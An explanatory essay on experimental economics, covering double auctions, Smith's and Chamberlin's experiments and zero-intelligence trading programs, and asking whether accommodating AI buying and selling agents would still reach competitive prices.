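# Will markets of accommodating AI buyers and sellers still find competitive prices?

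## What is a competitive price, and what makes a trader accommodating?

In economics, the competitive price of a good is the price at which the quantity that buyers want equals the quantity that sellers offer. At that price, goods tend to go from the sellers who can supply them most cheaply to the buyers who value them most. The price also shows how scarce the good is, even though each trader knows only what the good is worth to them or what it costs them to supply.

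Some traders are now AI agents, programs built on large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can search for goods, haggle and pay on a person's behalf. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had agents based on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, with an agent on each side and no human stepping in once trading began. Ordinary retail is further behind. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a payment "Wallet" from OpenAI that lets an agent complete a purchase within limits its user sets, but the retailer Target's chief executive still credits agents with only a small amount of sales.

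Some AI agents concede readily. If such agents do much of the buying and selling, will prices still be competitive? A market with eight traders is enough to define "competitive price" and "accommodating" exactly, which the question requires.

### A market with eight traders

Four buyers each want one unit of a good, and four sellers each have one unit to sell.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' values | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
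| Sellers' costs | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A buyer's value is the most that buyer will pay, and a seller's cost is the least that seller will take. Economists call both numbers reservation prices. In a laboratory market, the experimenter assigns them. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, gave each subject a card with a private reservation price. He told buyers to count the difference between their reservation price and the price they paid as profit, but to pay their full reservation price rather than buy nothing.

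A price is competitive when the number of buyers who want a unit equals the number of sellers willing to sell one. At 5.50, three buyers want a unit (those with values of 10, 8 and 6), but only two sellers will sell. At 7.50, two buyers want a unit and three sellers will sell. Between 6 and 7 there are two of each, so two units trade and any price from 6 to 7 is competitive. At exactly 6, the buyer with value 6 is indifferent between buying and not buying, and at exactly 7, the seller with cost 7 is indifferent between selling and not selling.

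The surplus of a trade is the buyer's value *v* minus the seller's cost *c*. At a price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*, so the price divides the surplus between them without changing its size. If the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 3, the trade creates a surplus of 7 whether the price is 4 or 9. The largest total surplus this market can produce is 10, when the two highest-value buyers buy from the two lowest-cost sellers (10 + 8 − 3 − 5). A third trade would reduce the total by 1, because it would pair a value of 6 with a cost of 7.

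Allocative efficiency is the surplus that traders realise as a share of this maximum. As Sunder (2023) points out in *The importance of structural rationality*, it measures the total surplus, not how traders divide it. Sunder also lists the ways surplus is lost. Traders may agree to a trade in which the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's value. Two traders who could both gain may fail to agree on a price. Or an extra-marginal trader, one who would not trade at the competitive price, may displace one who would. If the buyer with value 6 gets a unit instead of the buyer with value 8, the market loses 2 of its maximum surplus of 10, and efficiency falls to 80%.

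Price dispersion needs a little more care. Smith measured it with a number called alpha, the standard deviation of trade prices around the competitive price, as a percentage of that price:

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

Here P₀ is the competitive price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around P₀, not around their average. For example, if P₀ is 6.50, the middle of the range, and both trades happen at 5.50, alpha is 15% even though the two prices are identical, because both are 1.00 below P₀.

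These measures can give different results, as four possible trading days in the same market show. Each pair in the table lists the buyer's value, then the seller's cost.

| Trades and prices | Units traded | Surplus | Efficiency | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–3 and 8–5, both at 6.50 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 10–3 and 8–5, both at 5.50 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 7 | 3 | 15% |
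| 10–5 and 6–3, both at 6 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| 10–9, 8–7, 6–5 and 4–3, at 9.50, 7.50, 5.50 and 3.50 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 2 | 2 | 34% |

In the bottom row, everybody trades and gains, and the average price is exactly 6.50, but the market still loses 60% of the possible surplus. Smith noticed the same possibility in the design of his own first market, where every buyer could have found some seller to deal with. He wrote that supply and demand only set broad limits on what traders may do. A market with many trades and the right average price is therefore not necessarily a good one, so price, volume, total surplus and the division of the surplus have to be checked separately.

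Price discovery is the process by which trading leads eight people who each know one number to a price between 6 and 7. Textbooks often skip this process. Sunder complains that they replace it with an imaginary auction, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand before anybody trades. Smith later used the name "Hayek hypothesis", after Friedrich Hayek, for the idea that real traders don't need such an auction. The economist Albrecht describes the hypothesis as the claim that traders can realise the gains from trade with scattered private information and no central direction. Experiments with human traders, beginning with Smith's, tested this idea.

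### Four sets of trading rules

How traders look for a price depends on the rules for what messages they may send, in what order, and how those messages lead to trades. Economists call this set of rules an institution.

In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks publicly, at any time. In the usual version, a new bid must beat the highest standing bid and a new ask must undercut the lowest standing ask. If the best bid is 5 and the best ask is 7, a buyer can raise the bid to 5.50 and wait, or accept the 7 and trade at once. When a bid and an ask cross, the trade happens at the price of whichever was posted first. The New York Stock Exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the European Power Exchange all use double auctions, according to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026).

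A call market collects all the bids and asks first and then clears them together. If our eight traders all submit their true reservation prices, the market operator ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, then matches 10 with 3 and 8 with 5. The operator stops there because the next bid, 6, is below the next ask, 7. One common rule sets a single price halfway between the last matched bid and ask, which here are 8 and 5, so both trades happen at 6.50. The New York Stock Exchange set its opening prices in a call market, according to Hachette Book Group's (1993) description of a collection of papers on double auctions.

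Traders don't have to report their true values or costs. The buyer with value 8 could bid 6.50 and pull the price down to 5.75. Economists call this shading. It is the sealed-bid form of holding out, which means risking or refusing a profitable trade in the hope of a better price. If the others bid honestly and this buyer bids below 6, he loses the unit to the buyer with value 6.

Sunder sees a trade-off between the two kinds of double auction. A call market may be more efficient, but a continuous auction reaches a price sooner. In a continuous auction, the buyer with value 6 can get a unit just by being early. A call market ranks all traders before matching them, so the buyer with value 8 gets priority.

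Shops and most websites use posted prices. The teaching site EconPort (2006) describes a laboratory version in which every seller posts a price, and then buyers come in one at a time, in random order, and can buy from any seller with stock left. Buyers can't make counteroffers, so they decide only whether to buy and from whom.

Pairwise haggling is the loosest arrangement, in which two traders meet, bargain, and either agree or move on. Smith contrasted his auction with an earlier classroom experiment by Edward Chamberlin, in which buyers and sellers walked around and bargained in pairs, with very little bidding by several traders at once. Who meets whom then matters a good deal. If the buyer with value 4 meets the seller with cost 3, they can agree on 3.50, whereas in a public auction that seller would probably have seen a better bid. Anthropic's office market was somewhere in between, since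 the agents haggled over individual items in conversation, but in a shared channel where several buyers could pursue the same item.

### Four kinds of accommodation

An accommodating trader gives up gains it could have held out for. At least four habits fit that description, and they differ in who receives those gains.

The most familiar kind of accommodation is conceding to the counterparty, the person or agent on the other side of the trade. In one exchange from Anthropic's market, a seller's agent asked about 75 dollars for an old folding bike, and a buyer's agent, whose posting had mentioned a budget of up to 100, offered 55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and the buyer's agent immediately accepted 65. In the eight-trader market, the seller with cost 3 concedes by accepting 4 from the buyer with value 10. The seller still makes 1, and the trade still creates 7.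 In this kind of accommodation, by definition, the trader stays within its reservation price.

An agent is sometimes right to concede. One participant in Anthropic's experiment, who would be dealing with coworkers, wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler". An agent that follows such a wish gives money away on purpose. Concession bias refers only to a systematic tendency to concede more, or sooner, than the agent's instructions or a rational benchmark call for, so detecting it requires knowing what the user asked for.

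A trader accepts a loss when it trades beyond its reservation price. If the seller with cost 5 sells for 4, it is worse off than if it had not sold. If the buyer has value 8, the buyer gains 4 while the seller loses 1, so the trade still creates 3 in total. But if a seller with cost 7 sells for 6 to the buyer with value 6, the seller loses 1 and the buyer gains nothing, so the trade destroys 1. Some market software blocks loss-making offers. The double auction that Struski and colleagues built for language models would have allowed such trades, although the instructions told agents never to trade beyond their reservation prices.

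A trader may also take the first acceptable offer without looking further. The buyer with value 10 sees an ask of 8 and pays it, while another seller is asking 6. The buyer has given the first seller an extra 2, even though no bargaining took place. Where prices are posted, this is the main way for a buyer to be accommodating, since it cannot make a counteroffer.

The remaining habit is going easy on rivals, the traders on one's own side of the market, by declining to undercut or outbid them. If the sellers with costs of 3, 5 and 7 all ask 7.50, and none goes lower to win a sale, they are being considerate to one another at the buyers' expense. Economists call it collusion when traders on one side coordinate to move the price in their favour, with or without an explicit agreement.

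In everyday speech, "agreeable" could describe all four, which causes confusion. A seller in a double auction who cuts an ask from 7.50 to 6.50 concedes to buyers but also competes harder with the other sellers. By contrast, a seller that accommodates other sellers can be expensive to buy from. It is therefore hard to predict an agent's effect on prices from knowing only that it is accommodating. The effect may depend on the kind of accommodation and on the trading rules.

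### Rules or motives?

Whether accommodation matters at all depends partly on an older dispute about why markets reach the competitive price.

One view is that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. Gode and Sunder (1993) reached this conclusion in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* after replacing human traders with programs that made random offers but never loss-making ones. Sunder later explained how the rules could produce this result. Traders must honour their bids and asks, and higher bids and lower asks take priority. The buyer with value 4 never bids above 4, so this buyer will seldom trade ahead of the buyer with value 10, even if neither has a strategy. Ranking the offers therefore sorts traders roughly by value and cost without anyone having to intend it. Sunder claims that a weak form of self-interest may be enough,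 in which traders refuse losses but don't try to get the most they can.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that traders themselves turn down losses and no market rule does it for them. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to them, because it cannot know that value. On this view, the random programs, by refusing losses, already had the part of self-interest that mattered for efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices in those simulations converged. They argue that prices settle only if traders learn from the bids, asks and trades they observe and use what they learn to pursue profit, though this requires far less than full strategic reasoning.

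Both camps need traders who refuse losses, but they disagree about whether that refusal is a feature of the market or of the trader. Sunder admits that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is hard to distinguish from a budget constraint. The camps disagree more deeply about prices. A market can be efficient even when its prices are erratic, so evidence that random traders realise most of the surplus does not show that they find the competitive price.

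The two views lead to different expectations about accommodating agents. If competitive prices come mostly from the market's rules, an agent that gives away part of its gain but never trades at a loss still meets the one condition that Sunder places on traders. If prices settle because traders chase the better deal, the price may stay wherever it happens to be when agents pass up better deals. Results from the random programs alone cannot settle which expectation is right, because those programs make generous or greedy offers only by chance.

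## How do human traders reach the competitive price?

Traders in the earliest market experiments mostly failed to reach the competitive price. In 1948, the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin published results from 46 markets in which his students haggled in pairs. Each market ran only once, and each student had a card with a value or a cost for a single unit. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) describes a blackboard that filled with the prices of completed trades while the other students kept bargaining.

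According to a summary by the economist Alvin Roth, reproduced in the blog post *Chamberlin vs Smith in Roth 1995* (2016), the students traded more than the competitive quantity in 42 of the markets and exactly that quantity in the other four. The average price was below the competitive price in 39 markets and above it in the rest. *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* (Berczi, 1979) notes that Chamberlin could explain the high volumes but not the low prices.

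These volumes arise because people who haggle in pairs don't know whom they are displacing. Bergstrom (2004), in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, proved that if traders carry on until no profitable deal is left, they make at least the competitive number of trades. To see why in the eight-trader market, suppose only one trade has taken place. Then at least one of the buyers with values 10 and 8 has not bought, and at least one of the sellers with costs 3 and 5 has not sold. Whichever two they are, the buyer values the unit at more than it costs the seller, so they can still make a deal. The traders will therefore reach two trades, the competitive number, and may go on to three or four.

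Bergstrom also works through a larger market, with 16 sellers whose cost is 10 dollars, 8 sellers whose cost is 30, 16 buyers whose value is 20 and 8 buyers whose value is 40. The competitive price is 20 and the competitive quantity is 16. If buyers and sellers meet at random and trade whenever both can gain, the probability that they trade more than 16 units is above 98%, and the most likely number is 19. Everybody who trades is better off, but each trade beyond the sixteenth brings in one more seller with a cost of 30 and one more buyer with a value of 20, which lowers the total surplus by 10 dollars. With 19 trades, the market realises 290 of the possible 320 dollars, or 91%.

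Chamberlin's procedure also contributed to his result. In four or five markets, one profitable trade was left unmade at the end, and he recorded it as made because he reasoned that the pair would have found each other with more time. His recorded volumes could therefore never fall below the competitive quantity. In 31 classrooms that Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok examined, students still often traded too much, but the volume was exactly right in more than a third of the sessions with experienced traders and too low in a few classrooms.

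### Public bids and repeated days

Vernon Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's experiment as a Harvard student and thought it rather silly. According to Bergstrom, Smith decided during a sleepless night in 1955 that the method was good but the test was unfair. He reasoned that anyone trying to show that markets miss the competitive price should use trading rules that give them a chance of finding it. So he adopted the double auction from the stock and commodity exchanges and ran each market for several "days" in a row.

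Smith kept the cards, and economists now call the method induced values. The experimenter invents a good that has no use and randomly divides the subjects into buyers and sellers. A buyer might get a card marked $2.50 and a seller a card marked $1.50. In Smith's first experiments the profits were imaginary, but from his next published study on he paid them in cash. A buyer who holds the $2.50 card and pays $2.10 takes home 40 cents, so the buyer has a reason to want the good at any price below $2.50 but not above. Only the experimenter, who wrote all the cards, knows the competitive price.

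To trade, a subject raises a hand and calls out a price to the whole room. The buyer might shout "Buy at $1.00" and the seller "Sell at $3.60", and anyone on the other side may accept. The two who make a deal then sit out the rest of the period. After five to ten minutes, when no more offers lead to deals, the period ends and a new one begins. Everyone keeps the same card and can again buy or sell one unit.

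Smith's first session had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with cards from $0.75 to $3.25 on each side. The competitive price was $2.00 and the competitive quantity was six.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Alpha | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Units traded | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The mean price was already close to the competitive price by the third period, while alpha (the dispersion of prices around the competitive price) kept falling with one small interruption. In the fourth period, one buyer and one seller who would not have traded at the competitive price still traded. Smith told economists that he had not expected any of this, and he repeated the experiment with other values because he suspected an accident. In eight of the ten markets he reported in 1962, prices moved strongly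 towards the competitive price. Struski and colleagues later gave language models the values and costs from the first session, so these figures are also the human benchmark for AI traders.

Another of the markets shows how the subjects got there. Sellers in it had much more to gain than buyers, and in the first two periods several low-cost sellers sold very cheaply, presumably because the profit looked good to them. Then they heard other sellers get far more. They bargained harder in the following periods, and the mean price rose from 2.12 to 2.91, 3.23 and eventually 3.34, against a competitive price of 3.40. The sellers stopped conceding to buyers when they saw from public prices how much money they were giving up. This correction requires traders who both have that information and want the extra money.

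Smith also tried to find a rule for how prices move. The rule he took from Walras says that the price rises faster the more demand exceeds supply. His own rule, the excess-rent hypothesis, says that the price moves in proportion to how far the gains traders hope for at the last price exceed the gains the market can produce. Suppose the last trade in the eight-trader market was at 7.50. Two buyers and three sellers would like to trade at that price, and their hoped-for gains add up to 10.50, but the market can only produce 10. One seller would be left without a buyer, so a seller will lower the price rather than earn nothing. Between 6 and 7, the hoped-for gains add up to exactly 10, and traders no longer have this reason to move the price. Smith's data fitted his hypothesis better than the Walrasian one, although he had only 15 short sessions and had not paid his subjects.

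Two of the markets did not converge. In one, all the sellers had the same cost of 3.10, so the competitive price would have left them with no profit. They held out for more, and the price settled about 20 cents above the competitive level. Smith then reran the market with real money, including five cents for each completed trade. The price reached the competitive level by the second period, and in the third every trade was at 3.10.

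In the other market, only sellers could call out prices, as in a shop. Five buyers accepted prices between 2.69 and 2.80 in the first period and then watched the price fall to 2.00. After that, they refused high offers, and the mean price stayed below the competitive price of 2.25 for the next three periods. When Smith let buyers call out bids as well, prices rose back towards the competitive price. In later experiments, according to Bergstrom, the side that couldn't call out prices again did slightly better, but the difference was small and the market was no less efficient.

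### Larger samples

*Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) reports 104 continuous double auctions, far more than the earlier ten markets, with over 1,700 subjects who each knew only their own value or cost. Prices converged after a few periods. Early prices were typically too low, which favoured the buyers, and the more than 80,000 recorded bids and asks show that buyers started out more aggressively than sellers. Smith's first session had the same pattern. Chamberlin's low prices may have a similar cause, but his students haggled in pairs, so the comparison is loose.

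MobLab, an online teaching platform, has an even larger set of data, from about 2,000 classroom experiments on trading and bargaining in ten countries or regions. In its standard double auction, five buyers and five sellers can each trade up to three units, and the competitive price is between 110 and 114. This is a rougher test than a laboratory experiment, because most classes played only one or two periods and most instructors didn't pay the students.

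Across roughly 9,000 trading periods on MobLab, students realised 81.5% of the possible surplus on average, and alpha averaged 28%, much higher than in Smith's first session. They also traded about 10% less than the competitive quantity. But prices did move toward the competitive price within a period. In a model fitted to the prices, the opening price is about 15% above the competitive price and the closing price is less than 2% above it. Since early prices here were too high, the early advantage for buyers probably doesn't hold in general.

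In the first three periods of the MobLab data, markets with more accurate prices were barely more efficient than others (the correlation between alpha and efficiency was −0.07). The relationship was stronger from the fourth period on (−0.41). About half of the lost surplus came from trades by buyers and sellers who would not have traded at the competitive price, and the rest came from profitable trades that nobody made.

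### When one side gets everything

In most of these markets, both sides earn something at the competitive price. Smith (1965), in *Experimental Auction Markets and the Walrasian Hypothesis*, tested a market in which only the buyers gain from that price. The 11 buyers all had the same value, and the 13, 16 or 19 sellers all had the same cost, which was $1.10 lower. At any price above cost, every seller wants to sell, but some can't because there are more sellers than buyers. The competitive price is therefore equal to the cost, and the buyers get the whole $1.10. Smith also paid a commission of five cents per trade.

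In such a market, any price between cost and value allows full efficiency (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018, *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*). The traders could therefore have split the surplus equally without reducing it, but prices still went to the competitive level.

In 1990, Smith and Arlington Williams reported a harsher version with only four buyers and four sellers, all of whom had some experience of double auctions. One side could trade 11 units per period and the other 16. In all six sessions the price reached the competitive level by the fifth period, and in 28 of the first 30 periods the subjects traded all 11 units. When the experimenters then reversed the imbalance, so that the competitive price gave all the gains from trade to the other side, prices moved toward the new competitive price.

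Nobody in those markets knew what was on anyone else's card, so a seller who earned a ten-cent commission did not know that the buyer was making more than a dollar. Perhaps the sellers would have refused if they had known. When Smith told subjects everyone's values and costs in four early sessions, prices no longer converged reliably. He suggested that sellers held out and that buyers gave in, "perhaps because of egalitarian motives" or for fear of missing a trade.

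Kimbrough and Smyth tested this with student subjects in Canada. Four buyers valued each unit at 17.70 Canadian dollars and four sellers had a cost of 15.40 per unit, so each unit traded created a gain of 2.30. Both sides also got a commission of 0.25 per unit. In some markets, one side could trade five more units than the other, as in the 1990 design. In others the difference was only one unit, which gave individual traders market power because a single trader could shift the competitive price by holding back units.

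Suppose buyers want 16 units and sellers have 15. The competitive price is 17.70, and a buyer who gets four units earns only the commissions, 1.00 in total. If that buyer seeks only two units, demand falls to 14, one less than supply, and the competitive price drops to 15.40. The buyer then earns 2.55 on each unit, or 5.10 in total. If buyers want five more units than sellers have, no single buyer can lower the price this way.

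| Market | Do traders know all values and costs? | Mean price in period 5, relative to the competitive price | Efficiency, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand too high by 5 | Yes | +0.06 | 99% |
| Supply too high by 5 | Yes | +0.04 | 89% |
| Demand too high by 1 | Yes | −0.90 | 91% |
| Supply too high by 1 | Yes | +0.21 | 91% |
| Demand too high by 1 | No | −1.80 | 90% |

Market power stopped prices from converging, but complete information did not. When demand exceeded supply by one unit and the traders were fully informed, only 5 of 274 trades took place at or above the competitive price. When the traders knew only their own values and costs, none of 269 trades did, and in two of those four sessions the price fell to the sellers' cost. The effect of market power on efficiency is less clear. The market with five extra units of supply was no more efficient than those with market power,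 partly because nobody traded in one period of one session.

It is also unclear how the subjects used their market power. Kimbrough and Smyth looked for buyers and sellers who held back units and found a few, but prices in those traders' sessions were not consistently further from the competitive level. In two of the three sessions with the most extreme cases, prices were closer to it.

### Where fairness shows up

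People do care about fairness when they bargain in pairs. MobLab students also played the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The most common offer was an equal split, and responders often rejected low offers. Average offers differed clearly between countries, but double-auction prices hardly did.

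In an auction with many competitors, a fair-minded trader has much less leverage. A seller who refuses to work for a ten-cent commission does not punish the buyer, who buys from another seller. A buyer who thinks sellers deserve half the surplus can pay more, but only for their own units. The market can therefore still reach a competitive price with a few fair-minded traders in it.

Generosity is a less convincing explanation when many people trade together. When demand exceeded supply by five units, the sellers in Kimbrough and Smyth's markets knew that a price of 17.70 left the buyers with nothing but a commission, and any seller could have accepted less. In the first period the price was, by their estimate, 1.43 below the competitive level, which gave the buyers more than half of the surplus. By the fifth period the buyers' bids had shifted that surplus to the sellers, so any generosity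 behind the early prices did not last.

Fairness may matter more when competition allows a range of prices. When demand exceeded supply by one unit, buyers kept about 78% of the surplus in period 5 if values and costs were private, and about 39% if everyone knew them. The second split is closer to equal, which would make sense if knowing the other side's profit leads people to share or hold out for a share. But there were only four sessions of each kind, and the difference in prices was not statistically significant. In two further sessions with market power, Kimbrough and Smyth reversed the imbalance between supply and demand after five periods, and the price barely moved, as if the traders had agreed on a split and kept to it.

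### Self-interest by design

These experiments show that people who want to earn money usually find the competitive price under double-auction rules, but not whether the rules or the desire for money mattered more. Smith changed two of Chamberlin's rules at once, making bids public and repeating the market, so comparing his results with those from pairwise haggling cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Smith doubted that a market could approach the competitive price unless traders had some chance to learn from experience.

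Motives varied even less than rules did, and no group in these studies earned money for being generous to the other side. Experimenters pay subjects so that they will pursue the profit on their cards and not some other goal, and Bergstrom describes how much importance Smith attached to this. The instructions in Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment told buyers to think of themselves as agents working for the experimenter, who would pay them the difference between value and price. The subjects also could not talk to one another, so the results are of little use for understanding price-fixing.

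Smith's market with identical sellers comes closest to a test of motives, since real payments removed the 20-cent gap while the trading rules stayed the same. But the payments made the sellers more willing to accept a tiny profit, which is not the same as making them more selfish. Gode and Sunder separated the effect of the auction from the effect of the traders' motives by keeping the auction and replacing the people with programs that bid at random instead of seeking profit.

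## Can traders who act at random reach the competitive price?

The idea that random behaviour can produce an orderly market predates the programs that made it famous. In 1962, the economist Gary Becker asked what would happen to demand if buyers chose irrationally, or even at random. If a buyer has 60 dollars and is equally likely to pick any quantity he can afford, then at 2 dollars a unit he can afford up to 30 units and buys 15 on average. At 3 dollars he can afford up to 20, so he buys 10 on average. His average purchase falls as the price rises, even though he pays no attention to prices.

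*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) traces the random-trader method to Becker's paper. Even though the traders had no strategies, the models were too hard to solve by hand, so the method made little progress until economists could simulate individual traders. Gode and Sunder did this in 1993 for the continuous double auction.

### How the random traders work

Gode and Sunder put three groups into the same kind of auction: graduate business students and two kinds of program, which they called zero-intelligence (ZI) traders. They ran five markets with different values and costs, each with 12 traders divided into buyers and sellers. A trader could have several units to buy or sell but had to trade them one at a time. Traders knew only their own values or costs.

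The computer picks one of the programs at random, and that program names a random price. The programs don't learn, remember anything or look at the market. An unconstrained trader (ZI-U) draws any whole number from 1 to 200 with equal probability, whatever the unit is worth to it. A constrained trader (ZI-C) cannot make an offer that would lose it money, so a ZI-C buyer draws a bid no higher than its value, and a seller draws an ask between its cost and 200.

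Suppose the lowest standing ask is 120, and the computer picks a ZI-C buyer with a value of 150. If the buyer draws a bid of 131, it buys at 120, because the earlier offer sets the price. If it draws 90 and nobody has bid more, 90 becomes the standing bid. After every trade, the computer cancels all other offers, and the remaining traders start again. Each period lasted four minutes for the students and 30 seconds for the programs.

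| Traders | Can they make loss-making offers? | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Yes | Close to 99% | Settle near the competitive price |
| ZI-C | No | Close to 99% | Narrow within each period, then scatter again |
| ZI-U | Yes | About 90% or lower | Do not settle |

The two kinds of program differ only in the ban on loss-making offers, so the ban explains the gap in their efficiency. The students could learn and use strategy, but they were barely more efficient than the ZI-C traders.

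Gode and Sunder also measured the gap between each trader's profit and what that trader would have earned at the competitive price. According to Ladley, this gap was much larger for ZI-U traders than for the other two groups. The gap narrowed slightly from day to day for the students but not for the programs, which Gode and Sunder attributed to memory or strategy.

### Why refusing losses is almost enough

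The eight-trader market, with values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 and costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9, shows the effect of the ban on losses. ZI-U traders accept losses, so any buyer can trade with any seller, and with enough time all four pairs will trade. Efficiency is then 40% regardless of who trades with whom, as on the earlier trading day when everybody traded. Gode and Sunder's ZI-U traders did better, presumably because fewer of them were traders who should not have traded.

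Now suppose that the traders are ZI-C and that asks can go up to 13. If a buyer with value *v* and a seller with cost *c* each make one random offer, the probability that the bid reaches the ask is

(v − c)² / (2v(13 − c))

as long as *v* is greater than *c*. Otherwise it is zero. The formula gives these probabilities of a trade:

| | Cost 3 | Cost 5 | Cost 7 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10 | 24.5% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
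| Value 8 | 15.6% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Value 6 | 7.5% | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Value 4 | 1.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-value buyer and the lowest-cost seller are more than 20 times as likely to agree as the buyer with value 6 and the seller with cost 5. The traders who can add most to the total surplus therefore tend to trade first. If pairs keep meeting at random and making new offers until nobody can gain from another trade, the expected surplus is about 9.3 out of a possible 10, compared with 4 for the same traders without the ban.

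*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) calls this order of trades the Marshallian path, after the economist Alfred Marshall. If traders follow it exactly, the buyer with the highest remaining value always trades with the seller with the lowest remaining cost. In the eight-trader market, the buyer who values the unit at 10 trades first, with the seller whose cost is 3, at any price from 3 to 10. Next, the buyer with a value of 8 trades with the seller with a cost of 5, at any price from 5 to 8. Trading then stops, because the highest remaining value is 6 and the lowest remaining cost is 7.

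Although no trader has learned anything, the range of possible prices has narrowed around the competitive range of 6 to 7 because the traders who could have accepted extreme prices have left.

Random traders follow this path only roughly. Brewer and colleagues simulated 1,000 periods of a larger market. On the exact path in that market, the first price could be anywhere from 30 to 140, and the sixth price, which was the last, had to be between 55 and 65. The variance of the simulated prices was 531 for all trades but 152 for the last trade of each period.

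Human traders follow the path too. *Marshall and Walras, Disequilibrium Trades and the Dynamics of Equilibration* (Plott, Roy and Tong, 2011) reports four sessions, each with six buyers and six sellers, in which trades occurred in the same order. The paper considers three explanations. The order could come from random offers, as it does with the programs. It could arise because people with the most money to gain are more eager to trade, which the experimenters tested by paying some subjects 0.65 cents per unit of laboratory currency and others only 0.02 cents. Or it could come from competitive bidding, since a buyer with a high value can keep raising a bid after others have had to stop. Competitive bidding fitted the data best, so the order of trade has at least partly different causes in human and random markets.

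### Which rules produce the efficiency?

Gode and Sunder later changed the rules of the auction one at a time to see what each contributed. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997) explains efficiency by rules that an outsider can observe, as long as traders follow them. In Ladley's summary, markets lose surplus in three ways, and a different part of the design addresses each. Traders who can turn down bad deals avoid loss-making trades. Several rounds of offers leave fewer profitable trades unmade, because a pair that fails to agree can try again. Public offers, binding contracts and priority for the best price all affect how often a trader displaces one who would have added more surplus.

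The loss from such displacement also depends on the traders who should not trade, even though they do not affect the competitive price once they are outside the competitive range. The market loses 2 when the buyer with value 6 displaces the buyer with value 8, and 4 when the buyer with value 4 does. But the buyer with value 4 is only a sixth as likely to agree with the cheapest seller. Most losses of this kind are therefore small.

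Gode and Sunder's rule of cancelling all offers after each trade matters far more than they suggested when they described it as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, tested the rule with 200 ZI-C traders whose values and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Average efficiency over 500 runs was 91% with the rule and 50% when offers stayed in place until someone accepted them or the session ended. The worst run with the rule was more efficient than the best run without it.

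Cancelling every offer after each trade helps because it gives traders another try. Without this rule, each of these programs makes a single random offer, so a buyer who values the unit at 0.9 but happens to bid 0.1 will probably never trade. A person would soon raise the bid out of self-interest, but these programs make a new offer only because the rule cancels the old one. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that several milder versions of the rule were about as efficient.

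Keeping old offers can also make prices less volatile. Ladley's review describes simulations by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which the market stored up to six unfilled offers on each side, and volatility fell as the market stored more of them. It also mentions that random traders become less efficient when they trade in several linked markets at once. Efficiency near 99% is thus a result for particular versions of the double auction, and it can depend on details of the rules that designers may think unimportant.

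### Is refusing a loss a trading rule?

Gode and Sunder called the ban on loss-making offers a budget constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat reject that label because no exchange knows what a good is worth to each buyer. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have brought. But to keep buyers from bidding more than the good is worth to them, Gode and Sunder also need each buyer to bring no more money than that. To enforce this second limit, an exchange would have to ask buyers what the good is worth to them, search them and confiscate any money beyond that amount.

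The problem gets worse with several units. Suppose a buyer values a first unit at 10 and a second at 8, and has a budget of 18. That budget lets the buyer pay 15 for the first unit and lose 5. To prevent that, somebody has to check each bid against the value of the unit it would buy.

ZI-C and ZI-U traders used the same auction, but only the ZI-C traders were highly efficient. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore read the experiment as evidence that individual rationality matters. Individual rationality here means only that traders refuse deals that make them worse off. They also cite an older theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, which shows that people who keep proposing random trades and accept only those that don't make them worse off will reach a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

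ZI-C traders fall short of that state because, as Brewer and colleagues note, they cannot resell. If the buyer with value 6 gets a unit before the buyer with value 8, resale at any price between 6 and 8 would correct the mistake.

The calculation for the eight-trader market also supports Gjerstad and Shachat. Its buyers and sellers were paired at random, without public bids or any priority for better offers, and still realised about 93% of the surplus. In a market that small, traders achieved most of the possible efficiency just by refusing losses and being able to try again.

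Outsiders do sometimes impose the ban. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values, so the trading software can check every offer against them. Someone who sends an agent to buy a single item can set its spending limit at what the item is worth to them, which makes *M* equal to *v*. This limit prevents losses even if the agent has no concept of a loss. A seller can set a minimum price in the same way.

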